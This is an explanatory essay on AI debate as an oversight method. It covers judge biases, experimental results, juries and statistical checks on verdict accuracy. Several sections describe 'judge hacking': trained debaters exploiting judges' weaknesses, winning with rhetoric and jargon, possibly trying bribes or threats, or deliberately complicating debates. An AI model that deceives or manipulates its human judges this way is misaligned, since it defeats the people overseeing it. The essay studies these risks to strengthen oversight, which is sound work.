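Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion instead of its reasoning. Consider the argument that all birds lay eggs, and penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would make crocodiles birds. Someone who accepts the argument about penguins but rejects the one about crocodiles is showing belief bias.

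Researchers can also compare verdicts on the penguin and crocodile arguments, which have the same form and so are either both valid or both invalid. If 60 per cent of people call the penguin argument valid and 10 per cent call the crocodile argument valid, at least 25 per cent of those judgements are wrong. In a debate, a judge with this bias accepts weak arguments for a favoured answer and looks hard for faults in other arguments. A debater who knows what the judge believes could exploit this bias.

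However, people who start with different beliefs can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose one judge thinks it 80 per cent likely that Alice's design is better, and another thinks it 20 per cent likely. They hear an objection that is three times as likely to come up if the design is worse. By Bayes' rule, the first judge should now be 57 per cent confident in the design and the second about 8 per cent. They give opposite verdicts even though both treated the objection correctly. A link between judges' initial beliefs and their verdicts is therefore weak evidence of bias. On questions with known answers, researchers can more usefully test whether debate helps judges who initially favour the wrong answer.

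Rahman and colleagues (2025) checked for bias in verdicts on claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judges' beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
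| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. For the sceptics, its final advantage over a single adviser was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. When judges began with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, the mainstream judges kept the right answer in only 39.5 per cent of sessions, compared with 60.9 per cent for the sceptics. People who distrust official advice may also be slower to trust an AI system, but the study didn't test this.

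This is encouraging, though it is less clear that debate overcame belief bias. The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, so their beliefs hadn't put either at much of a disadvantage overall. Mainstream beliefs can also point to the wrong answer. One of the claims was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, and someone who trusts masks in general might wrongly reject it. A sharper test would separate the claims on which a belief points towards the truth from those on which it points away.

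The comparison with consultancy also has a flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly because those 51 had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection could account for some of the ten-point difference between the two formats.

Judges also gave more accurate probabilities after debates than after consultancies, in which they talked to a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

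The published version of the study adds human verdicts on climate change. Across the two topics, Rahman and colleagues found debate ahead of consultancy by 4 to 10 points. The advantage was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably smaller on climate claims.

### Beliefs that point the wrong way

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) designed their questions so that they could check verdicts for a known bias. For each of ten topics, they wrote a true and a false general belief, then pairs of specific claims, with one claim fitting each belief. For example, someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that American policy on these aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research. In fact, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. About half of the people in each condition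 held the false general belief.

People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, though guessing could explain part of that gain. Debate changed more wrong answers to right ones than the reverse. Consulting a single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate.

A further condition tested whether a debate changes people's general beliefs or only their answer to one question. People read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about as often as people asked about the debated claim. This is what one would expect if debates changed general beliefs, for example if the debate about passenger flights had convinced people that supersonic aircraft exist. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 49 to 67 per cent, so they may have been guessing.

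Majority voting improved accuracy by only a point or so in this study. The gain of nearly 20 points reported earlier compares groups before a debate with groups after one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of voting. After the debate, the individual judges were right about 61 per cent of the time, and their majority verdicts were right 62.5 per cent of the time. Giving confident judges more weight raised the figure to 65.3 per cent. Three judges who were each right 61 per cent of the time and erred independently would reach about 67 per cent by simple majority. With only about 72 groups, it's impossible to tell whether the shortfall means that the judges shared mistakes.

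Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy here. Verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence were right 74 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent barely improved accuracy and left only 28 per cent of the verdicts. People who were less sure before the debate gained about four points more from it than the others did, though that difference could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues found no such link between confidence and accuracy. Their most confident judges were right less than half the time, and surer judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the side with the rhetoric. A developer who discards verdicts from unsure judges might therefore get more accurate results from plain debates but less accurate ones once debaters have learned to manipulate, because the filter would keep the verdicts that the rhetoric had produced.

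### Model judges respond differently

Carro and colleagues also told AI models to adopt the true or the false general belief and then had them judge the same debates. Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched in its assigned belief after the debates. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. With the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, so debate corrected some of Gemini's errors.

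The instructions may partly explain this. The researchers told the models to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps a false belief may just be giving more weight to the first instruction. People's beliefs don't come from a prompt, so these results are weak evidence about belief bias in people.

When a panel consisted of copies of one model, discussion was also more likely to overturn a lone right answer than a lone wrong one. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer gave it up 17.7 per cent of the time. When the panel consisted of different models with different personas, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7 per cent of the time and wrong answers 25.8 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy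 of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. This fits the general rule that pooling helps when judges make different mistakes.

Testing for human biases on models that imitate people would be cheaper than collecting thousands of human verdicts. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge and compared its verdicts with that person's. After debates, the two agreed 66.1 per cent of the time. That is only slightly more than the 61 per cent expected if they erred independently, given that the people were right about 70 per cent of the time and the models about 78 per cent. A model given no personal details agreed with the human judges slightly more often, 67.9 per cent of the time.

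These imitations were crude, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But in the safety case sketch, the agent trains on the verdicts of a model that is supposed to imitate human judges. Anyone checking that model for bias would have to look for both the biases it has copied from people and its own.

### How debate can both correct bias and reward it

These studies appear to support opposite conclusions. In the trials by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, debate moved people towards the truth, including people who began with mistaken beliefs. Liu and colleagues found that a debater could win extra verdicts with bad arguments and jargon, even with an opponent there to object. Irving and Askell had thought either result was possible, depending on whether judges are willing to drop a bias when someone points it out.

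The conclusions are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The trials that measured correction compared verdicts after a debate with verdicts before it, or with verdicts after consultancy. Liu and colleagues compared two styles of debating and had no condition in which people judged without a debate or heard a single adviser. Their results therefore don't show whether debate makes judges more or less vulnerable to rhetoric than the alternatives do. For example, jargon might sway judges even more when no opposing debater explains it.

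A debate can make judges more accurate even when rhetoric helps a liar. Suppose judges are right 45 per cent of the time before a debate and 60 per cent after a plain one. If a liar adds rhetoric that lowers the judges' accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, they are right 51.4 per cent of the time, which is still more often than before the debate. An honest debater would also gain by using rhetoric.

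Such gains matter more during training than in a single trial, because debaters keep whatever wins. A style that adds 8.6 percentage points to a debater's win rate will spread until both sides use it all the time, much as the critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues kept writing longer and longer criticisms. If the dishonest debater discovers the style first, it will win most debates on questions where the honest debater would otherwise win between 50 and 58.6 per cent of the time, so training will reward lying for a while.

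It is unknown what happens when both sides use rhetoric, and Liu and colleagues never tested this. The effects might cancel out, leaving the verdicts about as accurate as before and the debates harder to read. Or rhetoric might help lies more than the truth, since a debater with good evidence needs it less. Liu and colleagues also told their debaters which tricks to use, so nobody yet knows which ones a system would discover by training against human judges, or how much several tricks combined would affect verdicts.

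The optimistic trials are good evidence that people, including those with mistaken beliefs, can benefit from hearing two sides. But the debaters in those trials hadn't trained against the judges, so it would be risky for a developer to assume the same benefit after many rounds of training.

### Using the tests where nobody knows the answer

All of these studies used questions with known answers. Rahman's and Carro's teams needed those answers to know which judges had moved towards the truth. But the test that Liu and colleagues ran could work on the caching question with little change. Researchers would rewrite Bob's half of the debate in heavier jargon for one group of judges, rewrite Alice's half in the same way for another group, and compare the verdicts.

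It is hard to find changes that are truly irrelevant. The name on a résumé clearly is, but in a debate about research, a technical term may be more precise than an everyday phrase, a longer answer may deal with an objection that a short one skips, and who ran an experiment may be evidence of how carefully it was run. If judges respond to such things, the d/2 bound still proves that some verdicts were wrong, but the remedy might be to give judges more information instead of shielding them from rhetoric. Speaking order is one of the few features that should never matter, provided both debaters write at the same time, so that neither can reply to the other within a round.

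A looser check is whether verdicts look reasonable to people who have more time. Irving and Askell mention such a comparison as a way to pick out good judges, and Buhl and colleagues would accept "roughly reasonable" judgements as some evidence. Suppose judges spend ten minutes on each of 100 debates. Another team spends a day on each without seeing the original verdicts, and disagrees with 20 of them. The original judges made between 15 and 25 errors if the slower team made 5, but between 10 and 50 if the slower team made 30.

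The slower team's error rate is therefore the important number, but nobody can measure it on these questions. Extra time corrects carelessness, as it seems to have done for the undergraduates who rechecked the proofs. If both groups share a wrong assumption, extra time is much less likely to correct it, and their agreement would make a wrong verdict look reasonable.

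## Biases that nobody has listed

Judges may pass every test for known biases, giving the same verdicts when researchers swap the speaking order, lengthen one side's speeches or add jargon. To conclude from this that the judges rarely make systematic errors, a developer also has to assume that the tests covered every way of misleading them. Buhl and colleagues concede that "there might still be biases we are unaware of".

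### What a clean result leaves open

When an irrelevant change shifts the judges' verdicts, the size of the shift sets a minimum for their error rate. If the verdicts don't shift, the error rate could still be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

A judge could pass every such test and always be wrong. Imagine Nora, an engineer who believes that whatever works best in a short test will also work best in long use. She judges 100 debates about software for long jobs, and in each case the design that does better on short jobs does worse on long ones. Her verdicts don't depend on who speaks first, how long they talk or how technical they sound. If she says that a design will cope, she also denies that it will fail. Yet all 100 of her verdicts are wrong, and a panel of judges who shared her belief would unanimously reach the same wrong verdicts.

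Consistency tests do catch cruder failures. Suppose Alice's design will cope and Bob's won't. A judge who reversed every correct answer would say that both designs will cope but deny that Alice's will, which is a contradiction. Nora doesn't contradict herself, because all her errors follow from one coherent but false belief, like the nineteenth-century belief in the aether.

A clean result is still some evidence that the judges are reliable, since people who resist ten known tricks may be better at resisting an eleventh. The evidence is weaker the more often judges with an unlisted weakness would also pass. Suppose a developer initially thinks it equally likely that the judges are reliable or that they have such a weakness, and that reliable judges would pass 90 per cent of the time. A clean result then raises the probability that the judges are reliable from 50 to only 53 per cent if judges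 with the weakness would pass 80 per cent of the time, but to 75 per cent if they would pass 30 per cent of the time.

### Why the list may be incomplete

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, note that researchers have identified over 200 biases. Some have several names, the mental processes behind them are often unclear, and there is still no scientific classification. Without one, researchers can't use gaps in the list to predict undiscovered biases, the way Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict undiscovered elements.

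Even well-known biases may be stronger or weaker in a debate than in the laboratory. Base rate neglect, for example, is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging how likely it is. Psychologists originally thought that people ignored base rates, but later reviews found that people do use them. How much weight people give them also depends on how far they trust the source, and in a debate each side tries to undermine the judge's trust in the other.

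Courtrooms are probably the closest thing to debates that researchers have studied in depth. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments with invented cases in which jurors and professional judges showed hindsight bias, framing effects and several other biases. It describes this research as "far from furnishing a direct estimate of human prediction error".

The same review also reports findings from real decisions. Asylum judges differ enormously in how they rule, even though they receive their cases at random. Judges also sometimes seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting the next case to go the other way after a run of similar rulings.

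Researchers could look for such patterns in debate verdicts without looking for a particular bias. Suppose two people judge large random samples from the same set of debates, and one sides with the first speaker 70 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. On average, at least 10 per cent of their verdicts must be wrong, whatever the cause. But this comparison detects only errors that the two people don't share, so it would show no difference between two judges like Nora.

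Judges may also make errors because the work is monotonous. UK AISI worries that people who audit AI systems will struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. In real use, a judge might see 999 honest answers before the first dishonest one, and by then have stopped looking. Most trial debates wouldn't reveal this problem, because one side has to defend a false answer and judges know there is a lie to find.

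### Judge hacking

Psychologists, lawyers and advertisers discovered most known biases by trying things on people and seeing what worked. Training an AI debater automates that search against one particular judge. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a weakness in how the judge decides instead of by having the better case. A tactic that wins as often for false answers as for true ones is a clear example.

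Carro and colleagues take the term from *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). They say the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that it urgently calls for solutions.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, just as it might exploit one in the software that runs the debate. It also suggests that debaters might try bribes or threats. These can work even if the debater could never carry them out, as long as the judge believes them. A test for cognitive biases would probably not cover either problem.

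A trial can miss a trick that training would make common. Suppose a debater uses a certain phrase in one debate out of 10,000, and wins 90 per cent of the debates with the phrase and 50 per cent of the rest. A trial of 300 debates has about a 3 per cent chance of containing the phrase at least once. Suppose also that each round of training scales each tactic's frequency in proportion to its win rate. The odds of seeing the phrase then grow by a factor of 1.8 per round, and after 16 rounds it appears in more than half of the debates, even if nobody knows why it works.

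In both of the 2026 training experiments on mathematics described earlier, debaters learned to exploit a model judge. Kenton and colleagues also tested how much it helps a weaker judge to let Alice reply to Bob's criticism. The model trained this way became nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no reply. But even with this extra turn, the weaker judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start and deteriorated about as fast as the normal judge's.

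People won't have exactly the same weaknesses as these models, but a debater rewarded for winning can find human weaknesses in the same way if it gets enough attempts.

### Letting trained debaters find the weaknesses first

Researchers could look for unlisted biases themselves, using questions with known answers. They would train debaters only to win, then collect the debates in which a false answer won. If false answers win 40 per cent of the time on one kind of question and 5 per cent on another, the first kind needs a closer look. Once they suspect a cause, they can add it to one side of some new debates and measure whether the verdicts shift.

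In past trials, researchers have already done a modest version of this, without the training, by labelling the causes of wrong verdicts. But people can label only the causes they recognise. One of Khan and colleagues' labels, "too trusting", was for judges who went along with a dishonest adviser who had offered no plausible evidence. That label doesn't explain why the judges trusted the adviser, which a search for unknown biases would need to find out.

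Training against people would also take a lot of their time. With 50,000 debates and ten minutes per verdict, for example, the judges would need more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person. Most of the training would therefore have to use a model that imitates people. Researchers could then try the successful tactics on real judges, but this would not reveal any weakness that people have and the model lacks.

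It's also hard to know when to stop looking. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a claim that their list of possible problems with M is complete, and the proposed evidence is that "enough red-teaming has occurred". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. A method ecologists use to count fish could help estimate how much red-teaming is enough.

Suppose one team finds 20 tricks that work on judges, and another team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's tricks, so it probably found about half of all the tricks. That suggests a total of 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. If they had only 2 tricks in common, the estimated total would be 150, with 117 still to find. Both estimates are too low if some tricks are hard for any human team to find, and an AI debater might well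 find those.

All of these tricks would have worked on questions with known answers, so this remedy depends on the same doubtful inference from verifiable questions to non-verifiable ones.

### Juries with different weaknesses

A jury could protect against biases that nobody has identified, provided its members don't share them. Suppose an unknown trick fools 90 per cent of engineers but only 20 per cent of economists and biologists. A jury of nine engineers would almost always give the wrong verdict. A jury with three members from each profession would be wrong about 28 per cent of the time, and one with 30 from each only about 3 per cent. Fewer than half of the mixed jury's members would usually fall for the trick, so it helps even if nobody knows which profession is vulnerable.

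However, the liar can adapt by finding a second trick that fools 90 per cent of economists. If it uses both tricks in the same debate, the mixed jury of nine is wrong about 94 per cent of the time. Diversity makes lying harder because the liar has to find more tricks and fit them into one debate, but it doesn't limit how often the jury can be wrong. Carro and colleagues report a related argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that it is crucial for a jury to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards. Good average performance doesn't guarantee that.

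Discussion can also undo the benefit of diversity if jurors adopt the majority's view. Carro and colleagues measured this in panels of three copies of the same model. A judge that disagreed with the other two changed sides in 25.1 per cent of cases when the panel could end in disagreement, and in 53.8 per cent when it had to reach a consensus. Requiring consensus also lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Human juries may behave differently, but jurors can easily record their verdicts before they talk.

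There is little evidence that diversity itself helps. Discussion helped the mixed panels of seven models, but those panels differed from the uniform ones in both their models and the personas the researchers gave them, so either could have caused the improvement. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, but they had people discuss debates with two different AI models. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could be chance.

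Choosing jurors is also difficult. On a question about AI research, specialists may all share assumptions from their training, while outsiders may not understand the argument well enough to do better than chance.

### Letting debaters object

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the types of claim that people tend to get wrong. This might work even for unlisted biases, because a debater that has learned to predict verdicts may detect a weakness that no psychologist has described.

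But a dishonest debater could misuse a rule that lets debaters block claims. Suppose judges would get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a debater may block 100 claims. If an honest debater blocks 70 claims that judges would get wrong and 30 that they would get right, the error rate on the remaining 900 falls from 10 to 3.3 per cent. If a dishonest debater blocks 100 claims that judges would get right, the error rate rises to 11.1 per cent, and the honest debater may lose their best evidence. Researchers can check which of these happens by using questions with known answers and comparing judges' accuracy on blocked and unblocked claims.

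An objection may also come too late, because a judge who already believes a threat may stay afraid even after hearing that it was a trick. The rules could instead have a second person decide whether to remove the disputed passage before the judge reads anything. That person would need to be less vulnerable to the trick than the judge, and nobody can select for that when the bias is unknown.

### Whether opinion settles

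Researchers can also ask judges for a probability after every round. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the verdict depends on when the debate happened to stop. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that a losing debater might deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome less predictable, as losing Go players sometimes do. Late swings in the judge's probabilities could be a sign of this.

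There is little data so far. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, the judge ended the debate immediately after changing sides in 8 per cent of the human debates with wrong verdicts, or about two debates. The team categorised only the wrong verdicts, so we don't know how often this happened when judges were right.

Researchers can detect overreaction from judges' changes of opinion, even if nobody knows the answer. If p is the judge's probability that Alice is right, p(1 − p) measures the judge's uncertainty, which is greatest at 50 per cent. If the judge's probabilities are accurate at every stage, the squared changes in p from round to round must, on average, add up to the uncertainty that the debate removes.

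For example, a judge who starts at 50 per cent and ends at 80 has reduced the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 0.09. If the judge goes straight from 50 to 80, the squared change is also 0.3² = 0.09. If the judge goes from 50 to 80, down to 20 and back up to 80, the squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.81, nine times as much. A single debate like that could have contained real surprises, but if the average over hundreds of debates were 0.81, the judges would be giving too much weight to whoever spoke last.

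But a judge's opinion can also settle on the wrong answer. Nora would make up her mind as soon as she heard the results of the short test, and nothing later would change it. A trick that persuades judges a little more each round would also produce a smooth and convincing record.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between judges seems to offer a way to measure accuracy directly without knowing any answers. If two judges each have a probability a of being right about a question with two possible answers, and they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of agreement is therefore g = a² + (1 − a)². Solving for a gives

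a = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2.

If the judges agree on 82 per cent of questions, the formula gives an accuracy of 90 per cent, since 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The formula assumes that the judges do better than chance, because two judges who were each right 10 per cent of the time would agree just as often.

The larger problem is independence, because anything that makes judges err on the same questions raises the estimate.

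| Two judges | True accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% likely to be right, with independent errors | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Always right on the easy half of the questions, 60% likely to be right on the hard half | 80% | 76% | 86% |
| Share the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, 95% likely to be right on the rest | 76% | 92% | 96% |
| Two people like Nora, on her 100 debates | 0% | 100% | 100% |

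The second row doesn't even involve a bias. Hard questions are hard for everyone, and that is enough to make the estimate too high.

We can apply the formula to real jury trials. PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?* combines three studies that compared the jury's decision with the judge's in the same case, covering 4,185 cases in all. Juries reached a verdict in 3,918 of them, and the judge agreed with about 79 per cent of those verdicts. For that rate of agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 88 per cent.

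The same data show that this figure is unreliable. The formula assumes that judges and juries are equally accurate and err independently. If so, their disagreements should split evenly between cases where only the judge would convict and cases where only the jury would. But only the judge would have convicted in about 720 cases, and only the jury in 103. One possible explanation is that judges and juries require different amounts of proof.

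Both also favoured conviction in most cases, which produces agreement by itself. If they had ignored the evidence and convicted at random, at the same rates as in the data, they would still have agreed about 62 per cent of the time, and the formula would have put their accuracy at 74 per cent. Trial debates can largely avoid this problem by choosing at random, with equal odds, which side is right.

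With three judges, we no longer have to assume that they are equally accurate. For each pair, c is twice their rate of agreement, minus one. If Ann and Ben agree on 74 per cent of questions, Ann and Cleo on 66 per cent, and Ben and Cleo on 62 per cent, c is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 respectively. Multiplying the two values that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so Ann's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90 per cent. The same steps give 80 per cent for Ben and 70 per cent for Cleo.

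With four or more judges, there are more pairs of judges than unknown accuracies, so researchers can check whether the numbers are consistent. An inconsistency can reveal that Ann and Ben share a bias that the others lack. But a bias that everyone shares may not cause an inconsistency, because the calculation counts the shared wrong answer as correct.

Low agreement is easier to interpret, since at least one of two judges who disagree must be wrong. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of AI models to judge 60 debates, and the jury was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of them. The researchers had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so they based their main conclusions instead on the fact that a model debating a copy of itself has exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning. A model that expects to win such a debate is therefore overconfident.

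High agreement among judges is better evidence when they reached their verdicts by different methods. For example, some people might read a debate about two caching designs, while engineers who never saw the debate run both designs on long jobs. If the two groups agree, a trick in the debate can't explain the agreement. But few research questions allow this comparison, and those that do are questions someone can already check.
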